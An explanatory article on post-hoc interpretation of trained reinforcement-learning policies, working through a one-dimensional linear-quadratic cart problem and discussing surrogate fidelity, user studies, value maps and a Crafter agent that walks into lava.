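# Interpreting trained reinforcement-learning policies: value maps, sensitivity analysis, symbolic distillation and Koopman approximation

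## Policies, value functions and a worked control problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Engineers and researchers have used it to play video games, race drones, steer robot arms and control fusion experiments. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action from its current situation. In most recent work the policy is a neural network. *Koopman-Assisted Reinforcement Learning* (Rozwood, Mehrez and colleagues, 2024) lists poor interpretability and the need for substantial computing power among the usual drawbacks of such networks.

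Post-hoc interpretation is the attempt to explain a trained policy whose form was not restricted beforehand. Some methods plot the value of the agent's states, or measure how its actions respond to small changes in the input. Others replace the network with a decision tree or a short equation, study the motion that the policy produces, or examine the network's internal activity. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents or making them transparent by design, and finds no agreement on how to classify them. Explanations are also hard to check when the correct answer is unknown. A small control problem avoids this difficulty because a few lines of algebra solve it completely.

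### States, rewards and values

At each time step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment responds with a reward r, which is a single number, and a new state s′. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process. Often the agent has only an observation, which is a partial or noisy view of the state. For example, a robot in a maze may see just the corridor in front of it. A deterministic policy, written a = π(s), gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and that they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

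The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting also keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite, provided the rewards are bounded. If the sum is finite without discounting, γ can be 1.

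The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and follows the policy from then on. An agent that knows Q for every action can choose the action with the largest value. To choose using V, it must also know the reward for each action and where the action leads.

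Values at neighbouring moments constrain each other. The return from now equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state, so for any policy

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ],

where E stands for the average over whatever is random. This is a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the best possible policy it takes the form

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] },

with R(s,a) the expected reward. A problem that stretches over an unlimited future thus shrinks to a choice of one action, as long as V already accounts for everything after it.

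### Actor and critic

Many algorithms train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates V or Q, and its job is to give the actor feedback, which *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes as arriving in the form of the temporal-difference error:

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose the critic's estimate for a state is −50. The agent acts, receives a reward of −26, and lands in a state whose estimate is −30. With no discounting, the reward and the new state's estimate add up to −56, which is 6 lower than the critic's estimate for the first state. The algorithm therefore lowers that estimate part of the way towards −56 and makes the actor less likely to take the same action in that state.

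Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic. An analyst who still has the critic can use it as evidence, but its output is a second network's estimate, which may be wrong in states the agent seldom visited. Usage in the literature blurs the distinction between the critic and the value it estimates. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), for instance, uses "critic" to mean the value function. It is safer to keep "critic" for the network and "value" for the quantity the network is supposed to match. Some algorithms have no separate actor. In Q-learning, a single network estimates Q and the policy is to pick the action with the highest estimate, so an error in the estimates can directly cause a wrong action.

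### Why readable weights do not make a readable policy

Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute its action for any input. Saulières nonetheless traces the opacity of recent AI models largely to their use of deep neural networks. Even a small policy with one input, two layers of 64 units each and one output has 4,353 adjustable weights and biases, although the function it computes can be plotted as a single curve. Each unit in those layers forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function.

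Reading the weights one at a time does not explain the policy, because most of them affect the action in most states and none of them represents a rule. Their positions have no meaning either. Swapping two units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the table of weights but not the policy, and 64 units can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Nothing in training favours the ordering, or the way of dividing the computation among units, that a person would find easiest to follow.

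Even reducing the network to a simple formula would not by itself show what the agent will do. A policy specifies one action at a time, and each action changes the state that the policy receives next, so the agent's behavior depends on the closed-loop system, which includes both the policy and the environment. The same formula can bring one machine smoothly to rest and make another shake until it breaks. The reward used to train the policy also does not appear in the weights.

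### The worked problem

Let the state s be a single number, say the distance of a cart from a mark on the floor. An action a moves the cart by that amount:

s′ = s + a, with reward −(s² + a²) and no discounting.

The reward penalizes both distance from the mark and movement. An agent that never moves receives a penalty of s² at every step indefinitely. An agent that jumps straight to the mark receives a penalty of s² for its starting position and another s² for the jump, for a return of −2s². Spreading the movement over several steps gives a higher return.

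To find the best policy, note first that if the starting distance doubles, doubling every action too makes each cost exactly four times as large. The optimal return must therefore be some multiple of s². Write it as V(s) = −Ps², with P still to be found. The Bellman equation becomes

Ps² = minₐ { s² + a² + P(s + a)² }.

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets the one-step version of this minimisation as an exercise. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives 2a + 2P(s + a) = 0, and so a = −[P/(1 + P)]s. With that action put back in, the last two terms on the right come to [P/(1 + P)]s², which leaves

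P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² − P − 1 = 0.

The roots are about 1.618, the golden ratio, and −0.618. The negative root would make the return positive, which is impossible when no reward is ever above zero. So P = 1.618, and everything else follows:

- the state value is V(s) = −1.618s²;
- the action value is Q(s,a) = −(s² + a² + 1.618(s + a)²);
- the optimal action is a = −0.618s;
- the closed loop is s′ = 0.382s.

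At s = 1, staying put and acting optimally afterwards gives Q = −2.618, jumping to the mark gives −2, and the optimal move of −0.618 gives −1.618. Rearranging Q shows what any mistake costs:

Q(s,a) = −1.618s² − 2.618(a + 0.618s)².

An action that differs from the optimal one by δ lowers the return by 2.618δ², whatever the state. The return is finite without discounting because the cart closes 61.8% of the remaining distance at each step, so each reward is about 15% of the one before.

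This is the simplest case of the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory with linear motion and quadratic costs. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) works through the same system with a limited number of steps. Its cost includes a factor of one half, which halves the values but doesn't change the best actions. With one step left, the best action is to do nothing, because moving adds to the cost and its benefit comes after the last step that counts. The multiplier of s² is then 1. With two steps left it is 3/2, and after that 8/5, 21/13, 55/34 and 144/89, all ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. Each is equal to 1 + P/(1 + P), where P is the previous multiplier. The sixth is already 1.618 to three decimals, the same as the limit, so an agent that plans six steps ahead acts almost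 exactly like one that plans over infinitely many.

### Limiting the action

Real motors have limits. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) studies a two-wheeled inverted pendulum whose controller computes a voltage from four state variables by an optimal linear rule, then cuts it off at plus or minus 2.2 volts. The cart can have the same treatment. Let no action be smaller than −1 or larger than 1, and let the policy be

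a = clip(−0.618s, −1, 1),

where "clip" replaces any number outside the range with the nearest end of it. The policy saturates, meaning that its output goes flat, once |s| exceeds 1.618. From s = 5 the cart passes through 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.382, 0.146 and so on: four steps of full length, then ever smaller ones.

| State | Action | Reward | Return with the limit | Return without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
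| 1 | −0.618 | −1.38 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| 2 | −1 | −5 | −6.62 | −6.47 |
| 3 | −1 | −10 | −16.62 | −14.56 |
| 4 | −1 | −17 | −33.62 | −25.89 |
| 5 | −1 | −26 | −59.62 | −40.45 |

The fourth column is calculated from the top down with the Bellman equation: the return from 2 is −5 plus the return from 1, the return from 3 is −10 plus the return from 2, and so on. The limit makes no difference close to the mark, but at 5 it makes the return nearly 50% worse. Because of the limit, the formula V(s) = −1.618s² holds only where |s| is at most 1.618. Beyond that point V(s) = −(s² + 1) + V(|s| − 1), and the value falls faster than a parabola. The formula for Q has to change in the same way whenever an action leads to a state outside this range.

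Clipping a rule that is optimal without limits does not generally produce the best rule under those limits. *Constrained LQR Using Online Decomposition Techniques* (2016) notes that constraints complicate the design of the optimal feedback. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a clipped linear rule only as a baseline, with the same action limit as an agent trained with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm.

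For the cart, though, the clipped rule is optimal. Let W(s) be the lowest possible cost under the limit. W is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as s grows, because the motion is linear, the costs are convex and the permitted actions form an interval. Within 1.618 of the mark, the unlimited rule gives only permitted actions, so W(s) = 1.618s² there. When s is above 1.618, the agent has to minimise a² + W(s + a), whose slope at a = −1 is −2 + W′(s − 1). The next state, s − 1, is above 0.618, where W has a slope of 2, so the total is zero or more. Any gentler push than −1 therefore costs at least as much, and the limit rules out a harder one. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative states.

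### Questions to ask of the policy

The clipped rule is the policy to be interpreted, and we assume that an analyst has a trained network that computes it but does not have the formula. Saulières sorts explanations partly by their target, which may be the whole policy, one sequence of steps, or a single action. Questions about the cart can be more specific than that, and they do not all have the same kind of answer.

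The policy pushes right at full strength when far to the left, pushes left at full strength when far to the right, and in between cancels 61.8% of the distance. Fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, could produce this three-piece description, and the surrogate's fidelity would measure how well it matches the network.

Even with only one input, how much that input affects the action depends on where the cart is. At s = 1, moving the cart by 0.1 changes the action by 0.0618. At s = 5, the same move doesn't change the action, although an agent that ignored its position altogether would soon control the cart badly.

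The policy's actions bring the cart toward zero from any starting point. An analyst who observes this knows where the motion ends, but still has to work out what reward, if any, would make that behavior optimal.

Stability describes whether the closed loop brings the cart back after a disturbance, and how fast. Within the central zone, the distance is multiplied by 0.382 at each step, while further out it falls by exactly one unit per step. The Koopman operator, which describes nonlinear motion by linear rules for how measurements of the state change, is also used to study this question.

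Finally, one may ask how the network computes its actions, and here two policies with identical behaviour can differ. The clipped rule fits in a network with two hidden units and seven adjustable numbers:

a = R(1 − 0.618s) − R(−1 − 0.618s) − 1,

where R(x) is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit has a plain role. The first makes the action follow the distance and switches off when the cart is far to the right, which leaves the constant −1. The second switches on when the cart is far to the left and holds the action at 1. A network with 4,353 weights could match those actions as closely as anyone cared to measure, with no such division of labour inside it.

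## What a post-hoc interpretation claims and how it is tested

Some researchers train policies in a form that people can read from the start, such as a list of if–then rules. These policies are intrinsically interpretable, whereas post-hoc interpretation starts from a trained network. A search restricted to short formulas might have found the clipped rule for the cart directly, and the formula would then be the policy itself. If an analyst extracts the same formula from a trained network, it is a claim about that network that can be wrong.

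Saulières sets out two further distinctions. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the cart pushes left at full strength at s = 3, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. Model-specific methods work for only one kind of network. Some turn a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, into a machine with a finite list of states. Model-agnostic methods treat the policy as a black box, so the analyst supplies states and records actions.

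Papers define "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, reserve "interpretability" for models whose own structure is clear, and use "explainability" for methods applied after training. They argue that local explanations can build trust but do not let people fully reproduce or predict an agent's behavior.

Besides sorting explanations by their target, Saulières sorts them by how they work. To explain a whole policy, researchers put it into a readable form, summarise it with selected episodes or states, describe the environment in readable terms, or build visual tools. The readable forms are the most common, with 88 works in a selection of papers that ends in 2024:

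| Form | Readable from the start | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Hierarchy of policies | 20 | – |
| Total given in the survey | 54 | 34 |

The surrogate column adds up to 35. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state and ends at an action. The gap between trees and rules is partly one of format, since each path through a tree is an if–then rule.

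### Four claims about a policy

An analyst who presents a surrogate might claim that it predicts the policy's actions, or that it earns the same return. A more ambitious claim is that it predicts what the policy would do if someone changed its inputs. The most ambitious is that it describes the computation inside the network. Evidence for one claim may give no support to another, as the cart example shows.

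Take two rules, a = −0.5s and a = −0.75s, and start within one unit of the mark so that the limit on actions plays no part. Under any rule a = −ks, each reward is −(1 + k²)s² and the next position is (1 − k)s, so the return is

−s²(1 + k²)/(2k − k²).

Both rules earn a total of −1.667s², although the gentler one loses more through distance and the brisker one loses more through movement. They choose different actions everywhere except at the mark.

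Close agreement on actions does not guarantee a similar return either. A surrogate could copy the clipped rule everywhere except between 2.9 and 3.1, where it does nothing. In a 100-step run from s = 5, the original policy passes through that interval once, so the surrogate agrees with it in 99 of the 100 states visited. But when the surrogate controls the cart, the cart gets stuck at 3, and the return is −925, compared with −59.6 for the original.

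Suppose that the cart has two position sensors that always agree, and that the network uses only one of them. A rule based on the other sensor could predict every action correctly and earn the full return. If someone blocked that sensor so that it read zero, the rule would predict no push, while the network would act as before.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found a similar problem in trained networks. Their agent drives a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 networks to copy it, using the same data but different random seeds. Sample runs could have missed rare differences, so they worked out every state each network could reach and the probability of every transition. Eighty-two of the networks behaved identically and always finished all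 five jobs.

The researchers then gave longer tasks to five networks that had behaved identically on the original task. With seven jobs, one network always succeeded, two never did, and the other two succeeded 94% and 18% of the time. With nine jobs, all five always failed, although the optimal policy still always succeeded. A surrogate that perfectly copied one of these networks on the original task would have copied the other four equally well, so it could not have predicted which would fail at seven jobs.

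Even correct predictions for every possible input would not settle how a network computes its actions. The previous section gave a network for the clipped rule with two hidden units. Here is another, with four:

a = −0.618R(s) + 0.618R(−s) + 0.618R(s − 1.618) − 0.618R(−s − 1.618).

The two networks give the same action at every position, so they earn the same return and respond identically to any change in the input. To tell them apart, an analyst has to read the weights or alter activity inside the networks. The four-unit network uses separate units for the right and left sides of the mark, while the two-unit network tracks position on both sides with a single unit. Removing the unit R(s) from the larger network leaves the cart motionless just to the right of the mark but doesn't change its behavior to the left. Removing the position-tracking unit from the smaller network makes it push left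 at full strength on both sides.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a method that draws a graph of how quantities in a game affect one another. The paper acknowledges that the graph is meant to match the policy's behavior over recorded runs, not to recover the network's computations.

### Tests and the states they use

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, the usual measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same one:

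F = (states in S with matching actions) / (all states in S).

The choice of S can matter more than the surrogate. Suppose an analyst describes the clipped cart policy as a = −0.618s, leaving out the limit. This description is right in 32% of states if S is spread evenly between −5 and 5, but in 96% if S comes from a 100-step run starting at 5, because the cart spends nearly all of that run close to the mark.

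Exact matching is also a poor measure when actions can take any value. The rule a = −0.6s almost never matches a = −0.618s exactly, yet it performs only 0.06% worse near the target. The average squared difference between the actions is more informative.

Other tests draw on different states:

| Test | What the researcher compares | Where the states come from |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | The surrogate's action and the policy's action in the same state | Usually recorded runs of the policy |
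| Return | The total reward when the surrogate and the policy each run the task alone | For the surrogate, wherever its own actions lead |
| Prediction under intervention | The predicted and the actual response to a changed input or task | Altered states that the analyst creates, often unlike any in the recorded runs |
| Stability across seeds | Explanations from repeated fitting or training | Ideally one fixed set, so that only the seed differs |
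| Human prediction | A person's answer and what the agent does | Situations that the experimenter selects |

Researchers may also filter recorded runs before the test. Zhang and colleagues scored their causal model only on states in which the graph linked the action to at least one cause, so their results don't cover the other states. On LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the causal model predicted 88.7% of actions, compared with 85.1% for a decision tree. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the tree did better, with 94.1% against 91.4%.

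An analyst can test the stability of an explanation in two ways. Refitting the surrogate to the same network with a new random seed tests the fitting method. Retraining the network as well tests whether the explanation depends on that particular network or would hold for any network trained on the task.

Gross and colleagues ranked the ten input features of their taxi networks by how strongly small changes in each one affected the output. They tabulate 21 of the networks that behaved identically, and these have nine different rankings, although the same five features always fill the top five places. The researchers treat the rankings as evidence of internal differences, but a ranking still measures how outputs respond to inputs. Networks that choose the same actions can have different rankings because each network scores every action, and the scores can differ without changing which action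 scores highest.

### When fidelity and score disagree

Li and colleagues' SILVER method builds a surrogate from Shapley values, which divide the credit for an action among the input features. SILVER sorts states into clusters with similar Shapley values, one cluster for each available action. For every pair of clusters, it finds a recorded state about equally far from both centres. It then fits a linear formula to these boundary states.

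Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner. They used a network to reduce each screen to 16 features, then labelled each boundary state with the action the trained policy would take there. They fitted three kinds of surrogate to these labelled states, namely a decision tree, linear regression and logistic regression. Linear regression computes a single weighted sum of the features and rounds it to the number of an action. Logistic regression computes a separate sum for each action and picks the most probable action.

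In MsPacman, a logistic regression fitted to a PPO agent had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly. In RoadRunner, a tree fitted to a DQN agent (which uses Q-learning with a deep network) had a fidelity of only 54.7% but slightly outscored the agent.

Fidelity counts every state equally, even though some mistakes matter more than others. Choosing a different direction in an empty corridor may not harm Ms. Pac-Man, while the same mistake next to a ghost can lose a life. If mistakes occurred at random, a surrogate with 82.9% fidelity would match ten of the agent's decisions in a row only 15% of the time, and each mistake can lead to situations absent from the surrogate's training data. The choice of training data may have made this worse, because nine actions give 36 pairs of clusters and so only 36 boundary states, which come from the borders between clusters rather than the situations the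 agent encounters most often.

A surrogate with low fidelity can still play well because many of its disagreements with the teacher are harmless. RoadRunner has 18 controls for moving, jumping, ducking and firing, and in many situations several of them may work equally well. Other disagreements may correct the teacher's mistakes. If training had left the cart with the sluggish rule a = −0.2s, its return near the mark would be −2.89s². An analyst who wrongly described this policy as a = −0.618s would have a surrogate that earned a much better return, −1.62s².

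In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the boundary states and fitted surrogates to all the states the policy visited. The trees then matched the returns of the PPO and DQN agents in MsPacman almost exactly. On LunarLander with DQN, the surrogate with lower fidelity still achieved the higher return. A tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states and achieved 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and achieved 198.4%. Percentages of return can mislead because they depend on where zero lies. For the cart, whose returns are never positive, 200% would mean a return twice as negative.

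Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants a simple controller to replace the network. But fidelity should come first for someone who wants to know what the network does, since a surrogate that earns twice the network's return is behaving differently from it.

Linear regression did far worse on LunarLander, scoring −1,471% of the DQN agent's return. The game numbers the left engine 1, the main engine 2 and the right engine 3, so a method that chooses an action by rounding one number treats the main engine as halfway between left and right.

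Perfect fidelity can be uninformative too. One of the MsPacman agents, trained with the actor-critic algorithm A2C, took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a decision tree with no splits matched it perfectly. A useful baseline is to always predict the policy's most common action and measure how much the surrogate improves on that.

Qian and colleagues print the trees in *ReShap* cut down to three levels so that people can read them. The fidelity and return figures are for the full trees, so readers do not know how well the printed trees match the policy.

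Formulas that perform similarly can still explain a policy differently. For a PPO agent on CartPole, Li and colleagues' formula gives the pole's angle and angular velocity equal weight. The formula in *ReShap* gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight, yet Qian and colleagues report that the two methods perform comparably. The formulas may have been derived from different networks, so the difference in weights could come from the agents as well as the methods.

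### Whether people can predict the agent

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give human judgement. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for explanations, concentrates on fidelity and stability because people tend to prefer simple explanations and may reward persuasive ones. It also cites the time and cost of human studies. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) calls for more human studies that measure what people can do with an explanation, rather than whether they feel they understand it.

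*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 100 participants. The researchers trained separate Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to stay alive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to identify that agent's goal. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

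| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The advantage of the reward forecasts came mostly from the agent that tried to lose a life. Participants recognised it 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards, and did little better than chance on the other three. When participants were shown the sentences about the next action, their more confident answers were less likely to be right. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. The most useful explanation was a recording of behavior, which does not describe the network's computation.

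Zhang and colleagues asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS, a simple game of that type. All eight answers were correct with the causal graph, and four of eight were correct without it, although players in that condition could look back at earlier states and see Shapley values. If each player answered once in each condition, four players did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph had no effect, all four differences would still favor the same condition one time in eight, so this is weak evidence, and the researchers call the study exploratory. Larger studies can have the same problem. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) divided 38 people among three groups, a design meant to detect only large effects.

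In a user study, what participants are asked matters as much as how many there are. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree for MsPacman and asked them to work out its action in four situations. The paper describes these situations by the values of features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree first tests feature 13, so nobody could have followed it from those values. A more basic problem is that an answer counts as correct if it matches the tree's action, even if the original agent would have acted differently. A tree that misrepresented the agent could therefore score just as well if people found it easy to follow.

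## Plotting value functions and maps of visited states

An analyst can also study a policy without fitting a surrogate to it. If the critic is still available, plotting its value estimates over many states shows where it predicts high or low returns. For policies that take images as input, researchers often plot the network's internal activations instead and look for groups of similar states.

### How to draw a value map

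To plot a value function, the analyst chooses one or two state variables, such as a car's position and speed, sets a range for each, and holds the other variables fixed. Two variables with 100 steps each make a grid of 10,000 states, and the analyst draws the critic's estimate for each state as a colour or a height. A critic that estimates V takes only the state as input. A DQN outputs a separate Q for every action, so the analyst plots the largest. A critic that estimates Q for continuous actions also takes an action as input, usually the one the policy would choose in that state.

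It helps to add arrows for the policy's actions and lines for recorded runs to a value map, because the map alone doesn't show what the agent does. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses arrows for a car that has to climb a hill on its left to gain enough speed to climb the one on its right. The state is only the car's position and speed, so one plot can show both. The paper puts the trained policy's arrows next to those of its surrogates so readers can see where they differ.

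Following the arrows from state to state shows where the agent ends up. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does this for agents that can be given different goals. When the goal is at (3,4), the arrows from nearly every state lead to it. When the goal is at (7,3), they lead to several competing end points and the agent fails, which an average success rate would not reveal. The faulty cart surrogate in the previous section, which did nothing near 3, would also be easy to spot because its arrows there would have no length.

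One of the four common kinds of plot uses the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is what the agent gains or loses by taking action a once in state s instead of following its policy.

| Picture | What it plots | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value map | V over a range of states | Where does the critic predict a high or low return? |
| Action landscape | Q over all actions in one state | How much does the choice of action matter here? |
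| Advantage map | Q − V over states and actions | Where would a wrong action cost the most? |
| Value trace | V at each step of a recorded run | When does the predicted return rise or fall? |

DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN includes early examples of value plots. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the estimated value was about 17 while the agent cleared the lowest row. It reached 21 just before the ball broke through to the top, where the ball could bounce around and clear many bricks, and passed 23 once the ball was through. In Pong, every action had a value of about 0.7 while the ball was still approaching. As the agent began moving its paddle up to meet the ball, the value of moving down fell to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point.

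A value trace can fall because something has gone wrong, or because the agent has just collected a reward that no longer counts as future reward. The cart receives only penalties, so its trace can rise as it leaves them behind. Starting from 5, the trace runs −59.6, −33.6, −16.6, −6.6, −1.6, rising partly because the largest penalties are already in the past.

### Reading the cart's actions from Q

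The cart's Q is the immediate reward plus the value of the next position:

Q(s,a) = −(s² + a²) + V(s + a),

where V takes account of the limit on actions. Here it is for a few positions and actions:

| Position | a = −1 | a = −0.5 | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.62 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 | −2.62 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.65 | −2.62 | −4.89 | −8.62 |
| 2 | −6.62 | −7.89 | −10.62 | −15.14 | −21.62 |
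| 3 | −16.62 | −20.14 | −25.62 | −33.39 | −43.62 |

The largest number in each row marks the best action. On a finer grid, these maxima form a ridge that follows a = −0.618s, then stays at the edge, a = −1, once the cart is more than 1.618 to the right. At position 1, the coarse table gives the best action as −0.5 instead of −0.618, which lowers the return by only 0.04. At position 3, Q is still increasing at the edge, so a harder push would be better if the motor allowed it. With a trained agent, the analyst can plot the actor's own actions over the ridge and look for positions where they differ from it.

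The same data are hard to read if all of Q is plotted on a single colour scale. Between −5 and 5, Q runs from 0 down to −122.6. At position 0.5, doing nothing is worse than the best action by 0.25, which is only 0.2% of that range and too little to see. Plotting the advantage, Q − V, solves this problem. The advantage is zero along the ridge and negative elsewhere. For doing nothing it is exactly −s², because the agent incurs the distance penalty once more and stays in the same position. How sharply Q curves away from the ridge also affects how sensitive the policy is to its inputs, which is covered in the section on the policy Jacobian.

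V alone does not give the best action. It is −1.618 at both 1 and −1, where the best actions point in opposite directions. The slope of the map shows that the cart should move toward the mark, but choosing the action also requires knowing which way a push moves the cart. Suppose someone crosses two wires so that every push moves the cart the other way, making s′ = s − a. The value map stays the same, because the penalty for a push is the same in either direction, but every best action changes sign.

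A policy's values do not always identify the policy, even when we know how the cart moves. The rules a = −0.5s and a = −0.75s from the previous section have the same values close to the mark. The best action calculated from those values is −0.625s, which neither rule takes. Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same ambiguity in problems with only two states, where two policies can have equal values in both states but act differently in each.

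### Slices through many variables

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot often used as a benchmark, has 17 state variables, so a grid with ten values per variable would contain 10¹⁷ states. An analyst can plot only slices, each of which varies two variables and fixes the other 15. There are 136 possible pairs, and each pair has infinitely many ways to fix the remaining variables.

A badly chosen slice can give wrong values everywhere that matters if it combines readings that never occur together. The cart in the previous section has two matching position sensors. Suppose its critic uses their average. If the analyst varies the first reading and fixes the second at 0, the map shows −3.64 where the first sensor reads 3, because the average is 1.5. The real value at 3 is −16.62. A map of both readings with 101 steps each has 10,201 points, but the sensors agree at only 101 of them. The other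 99% can never occur, so the critic was not trained to be accurate there.

It is therefore safer to start from a recorded state, change linked variables together, and mark on the map which states the agent visited. The critic may be inaccurate even at visited states. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the temporal-difference error against the state to find where the error is largest.

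Linked variables matter a great deal in driving. Xu and Yu (2023), in *DRL-Based Trajectory Tracking for Motion-Related Modules in Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to keep a vehicle on a planned route. Its input has 32 numbers, of which 26 give the coordinates of 13 points on the route as seen from the vehicle. Moving the vehicle changes all 26, so the input must be recalculated for each position on the map. Xu and Yu mapped the critic's estimates twice, once with the vehicle's current action held fixed and once with the action the policy would choose at each position. They call the first map V and the second Q, the reverse of normal usage. The estimates are higher throughout the second map, as they should be if the policy picks good actions, and both maps peak around the point where the vehicle ought to be.

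Xu and Yu use these maps to explain why their method works. At 25 metres per second, the larger of their two networks had a tracking error 77% below that of a standard rule. But the reward penalises distance from the route, so a peak on the route mostly confirms that the critic has learned the reward. They also say that the critic's slope guides the policy during training, but that slope is the change in Q as the action varies, and the maps show how the estimate changes with position. Plotting Q against steering and acceleration would have been a better test of the explanation.

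### A value trace that helped explain a fault

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, used value plots to investigate why a PPO agent ended 69% of 10,000 test games by walking into lava. They trained the agent on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to mine a diamond. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 tasks, and gains or loses 0.1 with each point of health.

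The critic's value estimate starts high and drops quickly as the agent completes tasks. In the game that the paper plots, it is near zero by step 300 and stays there until the agent finds a diamond at step 610. The agent has no memory, so the critic must be using something in the current observation that indicates how far the game has progressed. Naderi and colleagues suspected the inventory, the list of items the agent carries. They took an early and a late moment from each game and swapped the inventories, changing nothing else. In 89% of games, the value estimate at both moments was lower with the late inventory than with the early one.

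The reward explains the rest. When few tasks remain, most future reward comes from losing and regaining health. With γ = 0.99, losing a health point now and regaining it ten steps later gives a net return of about −0.01. Entering lava ends the game with no penalty, so its value is zero, which is better than a negative return. Even a diamond adds only 0.05 if it is 300 steps away. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 72% of cases, and food, water or energy was at two or below in 99%, so the agent was close to losing health. These figures would be more informative if compared with the same figures for late moments when the agent stayed out of the lava.

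Naderi and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the reward. They trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, and it stopped walking into lava. It also collected diamonds and ate plants, the two hardest tasks, much more often. Part of that improvement may be due to the learning rate, which decayed faster in the second training run.

Naderi and colleagues also made what amounts to a four-cell value map. In states just before the agent mined its first diamond, they removed the diamond, the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, or both. In 95.6% of 3,483 states, the critic's value estimate was highest with both present. They conclude that the critic has learned when a diamond can be mined. This ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because a critic that added separate bonuses for the diamond and the pickaxe would also produce it. Their test with water is more convincing because,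 in 82% of states, having water in view raised the estimate most when the agent was low on both health and water.

### Maps of hidden activations

An agent that plays from the screen receives thousands of pixels, so a map that varies only two of them would be useless. The 2015 DQN researchers instead recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer during two hours of Space Invaders play by the agent and half an hour by a person. They then used the t-SNE algorithm to place each state as a point on a plane. Points from the two players overlapped, which suggested that the network's internal description also worked for states reached by someone else.

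t-SNE turns distances into probabilities. For each pair of states i and j, it calculates a number pᵢⱼ that is large when their activations are similar, and a number qᵢⱼ that is large when their points are close together on the plane. It then moves the points around to reduce

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Separating two similar states is expensive, because pᵢⱼ is large and qᵢⱼ becomes small. Putting two unrelated states side by side costs much less.

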